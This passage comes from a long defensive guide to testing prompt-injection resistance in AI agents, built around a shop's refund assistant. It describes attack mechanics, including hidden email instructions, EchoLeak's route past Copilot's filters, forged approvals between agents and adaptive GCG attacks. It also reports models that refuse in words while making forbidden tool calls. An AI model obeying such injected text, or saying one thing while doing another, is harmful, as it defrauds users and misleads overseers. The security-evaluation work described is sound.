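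A test can show that a defence is good enough if "good enough" means an acceptable loss and something other than the test limits the damage from each successful attack. At a 1% success rate, 100 malicious emails produce one undeserved refund on average. That costs the shop £20 if its code caps automatic refunds at £20, or £400 if there is no cap and the forged note is for £400. If the test was badly wrong and a clever attacker succeeds half the time, the same 100 emails would cost £1,000 with the cap and £20,000 without it. With the cap, the developers can launch on the strength of an imperfect test, especially if they also limit total refunds per day. A clean result is therefore more useful to a team that has already cut permissions.

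### Why repeated attempts don't behave like coin tosses

Because attackers can try again, some developers publish attack success rates after several attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a collection of attacks that had worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

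If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38.2% of the time, which is fairly close to the published figure. With a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 99.2%, far above the published figure.

The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over cases that differ greatly. Let *pᵢ* be the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*. The share of scenarios that fall within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ, and this is always lower than the result of putting the average *p* into the formula, unless all the scenarios are equally hard. Extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that have already fallen and on those that never will. An invented example with only two kinds of scenario comes surprisingly close to the real numbers. Let 60% of scenarios fall to 8% of attempts, and let the other 40% never fall:

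| Attempts | Published | Independent attempts at 4.7% | Invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 60.0% |

Many other mixtures would fit about as well, so the example doesn't show how the benchmark's scenarios actually divide, but it does show why the average is a poor guide for one application. The shop can't tell from the published 63% whether its support assistant resembles the weak scenarios in the example, where an attacker would almost certainly succeed within a hundred attempts, or the strong ones, where an attacker would never succeed.

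A test that gives the attacker only one attempt can miss how often attacks succeed once the attacker learns from replies, and how much that rate varies between scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack an agent over several rounds, revising its approach after each reply. The success rate was between 0 and 1% when they counted only the first round. In full battles against gpt-oss-20b, the attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine others, including three where it never won.

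### 272,000 attempts by the public

Gray Swan ran a much larger public competition with support from government institutes and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

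To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

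Participants controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. They could see the whole conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response before revising their text. The agent had one turn to act, during which it could call several tools. Most real attackers know far less than the participants did. The person who sent the phone-case email, for example, can't see Priya's request or the assistant's tools, but can send another email tomorrow. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within one turn. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but it isn't a mathematical bound, because a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

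The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. Participants didn't run out of attacks that worked, even against the most resistant models. The curve for Opus 4.5 flattened on the older benchmark, but that benchmark counts each scenario only once, when an attack first succeeds in it. The competition counted every successful text except exact duplicates, so a template that worked could count again if a participant reused it in another scenario or changed a few words. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same person, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The straight line therefore shows that further attempts kept producing successful attacks, but not how many separate weaknesses people found. By the end, Opus 4.5 had been successfully attacked at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its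 score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Those that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A static test set of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is.

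Gray Swan has continued the competition with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists one round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty against production agents, including the software around the model. Tests need this kind of renewal. Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer showed differences between them.

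### Two ways to count Claude Opus 5's failures

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced that benchmark with one drawn from the competition's first 2026 round. It contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own system card, OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol after fifteen attempts, on a different set of Gray Swan attacks. The test settings may also have differed, but a gap this large is a good reason to cite the source when quoting either figure.

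Anthropic also used adaptive attackers, and reported the results both per attempt and per scenario. These are the rates with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios | Opus 5: attempts | Opus 5: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
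| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Web browsing with auto mode | 10 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A reader who saw only the 0.56% for coding might think the problem nearly solved. The same test found a working attack in about a third of the scenarios. (Independent attempts at 0.56% would have broken about 27 of the 40, so the successes were again concentrated in the weaker ones.)

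The coding result is also limited because Gray Swan's attacker had trained on these 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. Attacks on weaker models often fail against stronger ones, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might find more weaknesses. But Anthropic's test also favors the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the deployment in advance and risk detection each time they try.

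The zero in the last row attracted the most attention, and The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was based on it. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. This calculation counts scenarios rather than all 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%, because ten attempts on one web page are not independent trials. Either bound applies only to pages and attackers like the ones Anthropic chose. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in just one scenario with auto mode on and in 81 without it, so most of the protection in that row comes from the added checks on incoming content and outgoing tool calls.

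In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Anthropic's figures are good evidence of that improvement, but they can't show whether general prevention is possible, which depends on how models work. They also don't measure any particular business's odds of a breach. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's similar figures are not "the probability of a production breach".

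### When more attacks teach less

Developers use successful attacks to train models as well as to judge them, on the assumption that training on more of them makes a better defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in November. It ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against each of two small open models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith collected more successful attacks against both models: 7,132 to RL-Hammer's 4,282 against Qwen3-4B, and 1,783 to 1,671 against Llama-3.1-8B.

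He and colleagues then trained each model on each haul in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was supervised training, in which the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without an attack. They tested the results on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that had played no part in training. For each trained model, they recorded the success rate of whichever attack did best:

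| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller haul | Trained on PISmith's larger haul |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

The larger set of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But with only 40 tasks, three of the four differences are just one or two tasks, and chance could easily have produced them. The eight-task gap for Qwen3-4B is larger, but it falls just short of conventional statistical significance in a simple test that treats the two results as separate samples. The two sets of attacks for Llama-3.1-8B were also nearly the same size. The study is therefore weak evidence that more attacks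 make a defence worse, but better evidence that they don't reliably improve it, since PISmith's 67% larger set against Qwen3-4B improved the defence by at most one task.

He and colleagues suspect that many of the extra attacks were rewordings of a few strategies, and they devised a way to check. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program then looks for a small set of recurring strategies that covers all the descriptions. Another model grades, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explain attacks from an unrelated collection. If an attacker keeps discovering new strategies, this score should keep rising.

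RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two rounds. He et al. built an attacker that earns an extra reward when a successful attack does not fit the strategies found so far, and it reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same models. Both older attackers already had incentives for variety, but these measured differences in wording, so the attackers could satisfy them by rephrasing. The scores depend on a language model's grading and don't prove that repetition caused the gaps in robustness, but they support the narrower claim that thousands of successful attacks can use very few distinct strategies.

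The training also made the models less useful. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after supervised training on either set. This drop may partly explain its lower attack success rates in the table, because a model that gives up on tasks has fewer chances to do what an attacker wants.

Repetition weakens the shop's clean result in the same way. If the 300 emails are 30 versions each of ten strategies, they tell the developers a good deal about those ten. As evidence about the next strategy someone thinks of, they amount to something like ten trials, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30%, as it is less accurate for small numbers.)

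Public test sets have gaps of this kind too. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) combined twenty public datasets into a collection of more than 440,000 attack instructions. They sorted thousands of these by six mechanisms for subverting a model, such as disguising where an instruction came from or supplying a false reason to comply. Widely used agent benchmarks test only part of this range. In an earlier competition built around an email assistant, where people could adapt their attacks, they favoured the mechanisms that those benchmarks undersample. Some newer tools try to correct for this. *AutoPI* (2026), for instance, reports the variety of techniques its attacker finds alongside its success rate.

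### Finding failures, comparing versions and catching regressions

Testing gives its most reliable results when an attack succeeds. The developers can learn that a forged delivery note can obtain £400 without assuming anything about independence or future attackers. They only have to check that the success is real. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defence, so they checked all their attacks by hand. The shop can check its dummy payment account, which is more reliable than asking another model whether the attack worked.

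Tests are also good for comparing two versions of a system, because many of a test's flaws affect both versions alike. The browser attacks may not resemble real ones, but a fall from 81 broken scenarios to 11 is far too large to be chance, so anyone choosing between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can use it. With auto mode on, the difference between one and zero is too small to count as evidence. Comparisons also need equal conditions. Anthropic warns that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the rest, because that model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. The ranking can also change with the setting. Opus 5 had the lowest rate on the competition benchmark, but without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more of the browser attacks than Opus 5 did.

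When developers change something, old failures can return and new ones can appear. These are called regressions, and two of Anthropic's results show why a team should keep testing for them after a clean score. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in a computer-use test, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Opus 4.6 resisted all the attacks in coding. Anthropic had said after the clean score that it would develop stronger attacks, so the jump may reflect a better test, a weaker model or both. Running the old attacks on the new model, and the new attacks on the old model, would separate the two explanations.

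The shop can do this cheaply. Its developers should keep every attack that has ever worked and rerun them all whenever they edit the instructions, change the refund code or switch to a new model. They should run each attack more than once, because a model's output varies between runs. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of going undetected in a single run, but only about a 3% chance of going undetected in five.

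## Why a tested prompt is not a tested system

The shop's developers sent their 300 malicious emails to a working copy of the support assistant. They could have saved time by leaving out most of the assistant and using a short script to put each email into the template, send the finished prompt to the model and save the reply. The script would not have needed a database or payment account.

A script that tests a prompt shows how one model, on one day, responds to text that the developers chose. In the real assistant, software selects much of the text the model receives, carries out the model's requests and displays the results. An attack can succeed at any of these steps.

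### What the script leaves out

| Part of the application | What happens in the script | What could happen at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | The developers pick the text | A search brings up an old email that a stranger planted weeks ago |
| Tool results | Lookups return tidy, invented records | A delivery note contains the forged instruction |
| Memory | Every trial starts afresh | The assistant saves a false "fact" from one email and uses it on the next |
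| Conversation history | Each email arrives alone | An earlier message makes the forged note look expected |
| Display | The reply is plain text in a file | Priya's screen loads an image and sends data to a stranger |
| Permissions | No money moves | The payment software pays whatever amount it receives |
| Other agents | One model does everything | A mail agent repeats the forged note to a refund agent that trusts it |
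| Model and settings | They stay as they were on the day | The provider updates the model overnight |

A test that sends one prompt and reads one reply also misses attacks that take effect later. If the shop gave the assistant a memory, an email on Monday could make it save a note that a certain customer is entitled to goodwill payments. Nothing would go wrong until Thursday, when the customer could send an ordinary complaint and the assistant would act on the note.

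*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 284 attacks on agents from the research literature, lists this kind of delayed activation among seven recurring patterns. It classifies only 57 of them (20%) as prompt injection and action hijacking, although that share reflects what researchers publish and may be different among real-world attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing an agent's whole trajectory, because a series of actions can do harm even if each one looks harmless.

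### When a model's words and actions disagree

If a test script saves only the reply's text, its results can be wrong even about the model. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools and asked them to take forbidden actions. Every model sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt reinforced the safety rules. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap between words and actions on a set of 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, the gap affected 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

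Both studies concern harmful requests, which are closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, so their percentages don't apply to the forged note. But a tester at the shop could easily make the same mistake. A tester who reads "I'm afraid I can refund only £12" will record a pass, and may never see the £400 tool call that came with it. Logging tool calls as well as text prevents this particular mistake.

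A prompt test can also exaggerate the danger. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares attacks on gpt-oss-20b alone with attacks on the same model inside an agent. Some goals that attackers never reached with the standalone model became reachable in the agent, while some attacks that worked on the standalone model stopped working. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly conclude from Microsoft's products that attacks on a model may not work on the system around it, and that testers who ignore databases and input filters will probably miss serious flaws. Because the error can go either way, a team can't correct for it by adding a safety margin to its prompt results.

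The result also depends on how far the tester follows the attack. A script that stops after one reply can measure only the beginning of a multi-step attack. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites WASP, an end-to-end test of web agents in which attacks diverted the agents in 17–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

### A refund tool that accepts any amount

Suppose the script does log tool calls, and the model generates a call to refund £12 in all 300 trials. The developers have learned how the model behaves in those trials, but they have learned nothing about the payment software because the script never contacted it.

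The shop's refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and pays that amount. Its developer assumed the model would work out the right amount, while the developer who wrote the model's instructions assumed the tool would check it. Each part does what its author intended, but neither limits the refund.

No prompt test could reveal this flaw, however cleverly the developers worded the emails, because it lies outside what the model reads. A more resistant model would only delay its discovery. The flaw can also cause harm without an attacker. If someone changes the order database to store prices in pence, the lookup for Tom's kettle will return 3800. The model may copy that number into its tool call, and the shop will pay him £3,800 instead of £38.

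The developers can find the flaw in a minute by testing the refund tool without the model. With the tool connected to the dummy payment account, one of them calls `refund(order=5120, amount=400)` and checks whether the money moves. If the tool rejects the call, that case needs only one trial, because ordinary code does the same thing each time it gets the same input and records. A few more calls would cover a second refund on the same order, a refund on someone else's order and a negative amount.

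Microsoft (2025) describes its own system prompts and detectors as probabilistic defences, and fixed limits such as access controls as deterministic ones. Developers need hundreds of attack attempts to estimate how well a probabilistic defence works, but they can check a refund cap, which is deterministic, with a dozen forced calls and a careful reading of the code.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal company data through it by sending an employee one email. The employee would not have to click on anything, because the theft would begin when they asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the stranger's email along with the company's own documents. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It has a severity score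 of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Copilot had several protective layers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of how the attack got past them:

| Layer | Purpose | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
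| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It did not recognise every way of writing them |
| Browser policy | Load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer came from | The email could tell Copilot not to mention it |

The first three gaps enabled the theft only in combination, and the fourth hid it. If the link filter had caught every form of link and image, the answer could not have carried data to an outside address. If only a clickable link had got through, the employee would have had to click it. If the browser policy had approved no service that fetched outside addresses, the browser would have blocked the image.

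The approved service is the clearest example. Chat programs routinely fetch outside pages to preview links. This feature became a way to send out stolen data only because a model that had read both a stranger's email and confidential files could choose the address. Someone who reviewed the service alone could reasonably have approved it.

A prompt test could have shown that Copilot's model would obey the email, but the testers might have accepted that result, knowing that a link filter and a browser policy stood behind the model. The test would also have skipped the retrieval step, because a tester pastes the email straight into the prompt, whereas Ravia's team had to get Copilot to retrieve it when an employee asked about something else.

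Ravia considers the root problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that agents' basic design flaw is processing trusted and untrusted data together (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). This supports building separation first. But the researchers needed about three months of attacks and reverse engineering to find the flaw, and a tighter limit on where images could come from would have stopped the zero-click version. People who favour testing or cutting permissions can therefore cite EchoLeak too.

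The repair took five months. Gruss said that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. It completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the flaw in June. Microsoft told Fortune that no customers were affected and that it was adding further layers of defence, but gave no technical details. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports that Copilot now strips the kinds of links and images involved from incoming outside content. It also mentions reports of new options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations, which makes Copilot somewhat less useful.

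Microsoft says it designs its products so that a successful injection need not harm customers, and looks for variants of every reported flaw. Even so, in June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of three flaws, in Copilot's Enterprise Search. The Next Web reported that it could expose emails and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* lists the problem as fully mitigated. The two chains used different features, so a clean test of one feature would have been weak evidence that the other was safe.

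### 720 attempts without a success

An unusually good result for Claude Code shows that tests of a deployed agent also have limits. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which has an automatic reviewer, the default. Before doing so, it commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

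None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same result. By the 3/*n* rule, the highest success rates still compatible with this are:

3/720 ≈ 0.42% per attempt

3/72 ≈ 4% per scenario

As with the browser test of Opus 5, it is safer to rely on the number of scenarios than on the number of runs, because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent.

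Every scenario was an indirect injection, so neither bound covers other kinds of attack, and more runs of the same scenarios would not show how auto mode handles them. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It also used its own browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions.

Later that month, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack by a route outside the test that succeeded 60–80% of the time in samples of five runs. These percentages are rough, because three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But a true rate of 4% would produce three or more successes in less than one in a thousand such samples. The two results measure different attacks, so they don't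 conflict. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's correction that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection. He agrees with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, which limits the damage from attacks that nobody thought to test.

The commissioned test also provides little evidence about auto mode. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so the test mainly shows how well the models resist these particular attacks.

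An agent's permission settings can change how often attacks succeed. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the coding agent Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The model and the attacks were the same, but the success rate was about three times higher with full access. Someone who tested only the prompt would have had no reason to check that setting.

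### Fourteen ways into six agents

Applications with several agents can be attacked at points the user never sees. For *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among the other agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output. In one failure they describe, the compliance agent reads an injected instruction to approve everything and passes a false approval to the orchestrator, which accepts it without checking.

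The researchers defined 14 attack routes and wrote 50 attack texts for each, revising texts that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. The agents' system prompts already told them to reject unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack enters | Routes | Success with prompt rules only | Success with all four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
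| The user's request | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

A team that tested only the user's request would have measured an attack success rate of 19% and missed the entry point where attacks succeeded more than twice as often. It would also have missed messages between agents, which never pass through a filter at the edge of the system.

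The four defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, checks on text entering or leaving each agent, tool access limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. Limiting tools by role reduced the success rate of injections through documents and tool results only from 43% to 34%, and did not reduce it for injections through messages between agents. But because the limits were in the infrastructure and not in the prompt, they blocked every attempt in the test to use a tool outside an agent's role, a benefit that a tester would miss by counting only how often the models were persuaded.

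The exact percentages are only a rough guide. Paul and Nandy presented the study at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and their system was a testbed that no company had deployed. For each route, they reported the highest success rate among three models from 2024, which raises the figures. With 50 texts per route, a measured rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 62%, so the ranking of routes with similar rates means little. The researchers didn't adapt the attacks to the four defences, and they expect that attackers who did so might succeed more often.

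The defence results also have problems. Paul and Nandy give an overall success rate of 4.2% with all defences on, but the rates in the last column average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes. They credit signed messages with reducing attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. But a signature only identifies which agent sent a message, so an agent that accepts a forged note can still sign its own misleading output. The study is better evidence that where an attack enters matters than that these four defences would work elsewhere.

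### What an end-to-end test must include

The shop can build an adequate test from a second copy of its own application. The copy should use the same code, model, instructions, tools and settings as the real assistant, with invented customers and a dummy payment account. The test should then include:

1. **Every entrance.** The testers put forged notes in emails, photographs, delivery notes and old messages, and let the application fetch them in the usual way. Pasting them into the prompt would hide failures in retrieval and labelling.
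2. **Whole tasks.** Each run continues until the assistant has finished the mailbox. Some runs should cover several messages from the same sender and, if the assistant has a memory, several sessions.
3. **The real screen.** Someone opens the draft replies in the program Priya uses while another program records every outside address that her computer contacts. EchoLeak's data left at this stage.
4. **Forced calls.** The testers assume that an attack has fooled the model completely and send forbidden requests directly to each tool.
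5. **Effects, checked where they occur.** The payment account shows whether money moved, and the outbox shows whether an address leaked. The model's own account of what it did is not enough.
6. **Honest work.** The testers include genuine complaints, such as Tom's, to see whether the assistant still deals with them.

Item 5 matters because judges disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 attack scenarios during long agent tasks. A language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded, while simple automatic checks found 15.4%. The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting canaries, which are fake secrets that have no legitimate reason to leave the system. If an invented customer's address appears in an outgoing email, the leak is clear without interpreting the model's intentions.

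Without the honest emails in item 6, an assistant could pass by ignoring every instruction in its mail. *AgentDrift* cites a finding that defences can pass fixed test suites this way, even though most outside instructions that agents encounter in practice are harmless and helpful.

The test can be small. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, has 35 injected samples and 10 harmless ones. It runs in a closed container with canaries already in place, and the published results include a version number and a date. The shop couldn't reuse its attacks directly, because they target coding agents, but it could copy the format in a day or two. A set of 45 samples is too small to establish a low failure rate, but it can catch a missing refund cap or an image that leaks data, and the developers can rerun it whenever something changes.

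### When a result expires

A result applies to the version of the application that produced it. Some changes void most of it, and others only a part:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every attack that depends on the model's behaviour |
| New permission or approval setting | Forced calls, and attacks that aim at the affected actions |
| Edited instructions or template | The prompt tests, then a sample of full runs |
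| New data source, field or attachment type | Attacks through the new entrance, towards every harmful outcome |
| New tool or higher spending limit | Forced calls to that tool, and attacks that try to reach it |
| New screen, email program or approved domain | Every way that displaying a reply could send data out |
| New filter, or a repair to an old one | The attacks it should stop, and those that were already failing |
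| Another agent | Every message that crosses between the agents |

A change of model probably matters most. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. A shop that kept its prompt but moved to a cheaper model could go from one end of that range to the other. If the provider allows it, developers should request a fixed version of the model so that they can choose when it changes.

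Improvements can also cause new failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier and reported the successful attacks to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The change was worthwhile, but a team that reran only the attacks the old version had missed would not have noticed the new failures.

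Another company's update can also make test results out of date. Anthropic tested Claude Code and Codex as they stood on 17 July. Anthropic noted in its August article that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic review the week before publication, which could change the results.

Reddy and Gujral recommend treating each new data source or feature as a new attack surface, with tests both before and after release. Results from the shop's forced calls stay valid longer than those from its other tests. If the payment code rejects £400 for a £12 order, it will still do so after the shop changes models, because the model plays no part in the check. The results hold until someone edits the payment code, the order records or the path between them.

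### When a prompt-only test is still worth running

The script is still useful. Changing the prompt can have a large effect. In one of their comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% by strengthening the instructions, though both the benefit and the loss of usefulness varied between models. A team choosing between five versions of its instructions can use the script to try them all on hundreds of emails in an afternoon, then run only the best one through the full application. The team can narrow down a list of candidate models in the same way.

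The script also helps explain failures. If a full run ends in a £400 refund, the developers can replay the exact prompt that preceded the bad tool call and remove one part at a time. They might find that the forged note works only when it follows the delivery record. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends testing both the separate components and the whole system, since some weaknesses appear only when the components interact.

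A prompt test is closer to complete for an application that only returns text. The recruiter's CV-scoring tool has no payment system to attack, and a wrong score is itself the harm. But other software converts each CV to text before it reaches the model, and may pick up words that are invisible on the page, so the recruiter should test with real files.

At the shop, the most useful result of a prompt test is a list of attacks that worked. Suppose one style of forged note works on the model in 6 of 300 trials. The developers can put those six notes into the delivery-note field of the full copy of the system, process the morning's mailbox and check the dummy payment account. If the payment code stops all six, they can fix the weakness in the prompt when they have time. If £400 leaves the account, they should fix the refund tool before launch.

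## How well separation holds, and what it costs

If one style of forged note fools the model in 6 of 300 trials, the shop can look for a model that better separates instructions from data, or it can put a rule in the payment code and accept that the model will sometimes be fooled. Both are forms of separation, but they fail in different ways and have different drawbacks, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

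### Measuring separation inside a model

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of separation that anyone can compute from a model's answers. Its dataset, SEP, has 9,160 test cases, each with an instruction, some data and a probe, which is a short unrelated instruction with an easily recognised answer. Willison gives a simplified example in *SEP Dataset*. The model has to modernise the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, but the text ends with a request to name the river that runs through London. If "Thames" appears in the answer, the model has treated data as an instruction.

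The test also puts the probe among the instructions. According to *ASIDE* (2025), a model scores well only if it carries out the probe there and ignores it in the data. Without the probe in the instructions, a model that could not name the river would seem to separate instructions from data perfectly.

As Narisetty and colleagues summarise the result, the models did not maintain a usable separation, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The probes are also much milder than attacks, because nobody revises them to get past a particular model. A low score therefore shows that a model obeys stray instructions even when they aren't tailored to it, but a high score would not show that it could resist an attacker.

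### Optimised attacks on StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign, the two training methods built to create this separation, stop nearly all simple hand-written attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested StruQ against two automated attacks. TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the injection, succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama model and 9% against the StruQ version. GCG, which uses a model's internals to calculate which tokens to change, still succeeded 58% of the time against the StruQ version, down from 97% without the defence. *SecAlign* reports that its method cuts the success rate of optimised attacks to less than a quarter of StruQ's.

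Jia and colleagues tested both methods on more varied tasks and injections in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). They also adapted GCG by giving the injected text the kind of structure that the defences rely on. Their scale runs from 0 (no attack works) to 1 (every attack works):

| Attack | Test set | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | MMLU-PI | Above 0.80 | 0.72 |
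| Adaptive GCG | MMLU-PI | About 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Adaptive GCG | OpenPromptInjection | 0.80–1.00 | 0.46 |

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya and colleagues designed an attack around the models' architecture. Narisetty and colleagues report that the attack had success rates of up to 85–95% against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, on prompts the attackers had not used to prepare it.

Narisetty and colleagues contrast these results with the "near-zero values originally reported". The contrast is fair for hand-written attacks, but the StruQ paper had already reported the 58% and called for more research on optimised attacks. The later results count more against SecAlign, whose developers had found it much stronger.

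GCG needs the model's weights, so an attacker can't run it directly on a closed model that the shop rents. This gives the shop only limited protection, because Nasr and colleagues attacked eleven of their twelve target defences without using gradients. Chen and colleagues also found that 68% of the TAP injections they generated against StruQ models were close in meaning to the original instruction. The forged note is too, since it asks for a refund from an assistant whose job is to pay refunds.

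### Training methods from 2026

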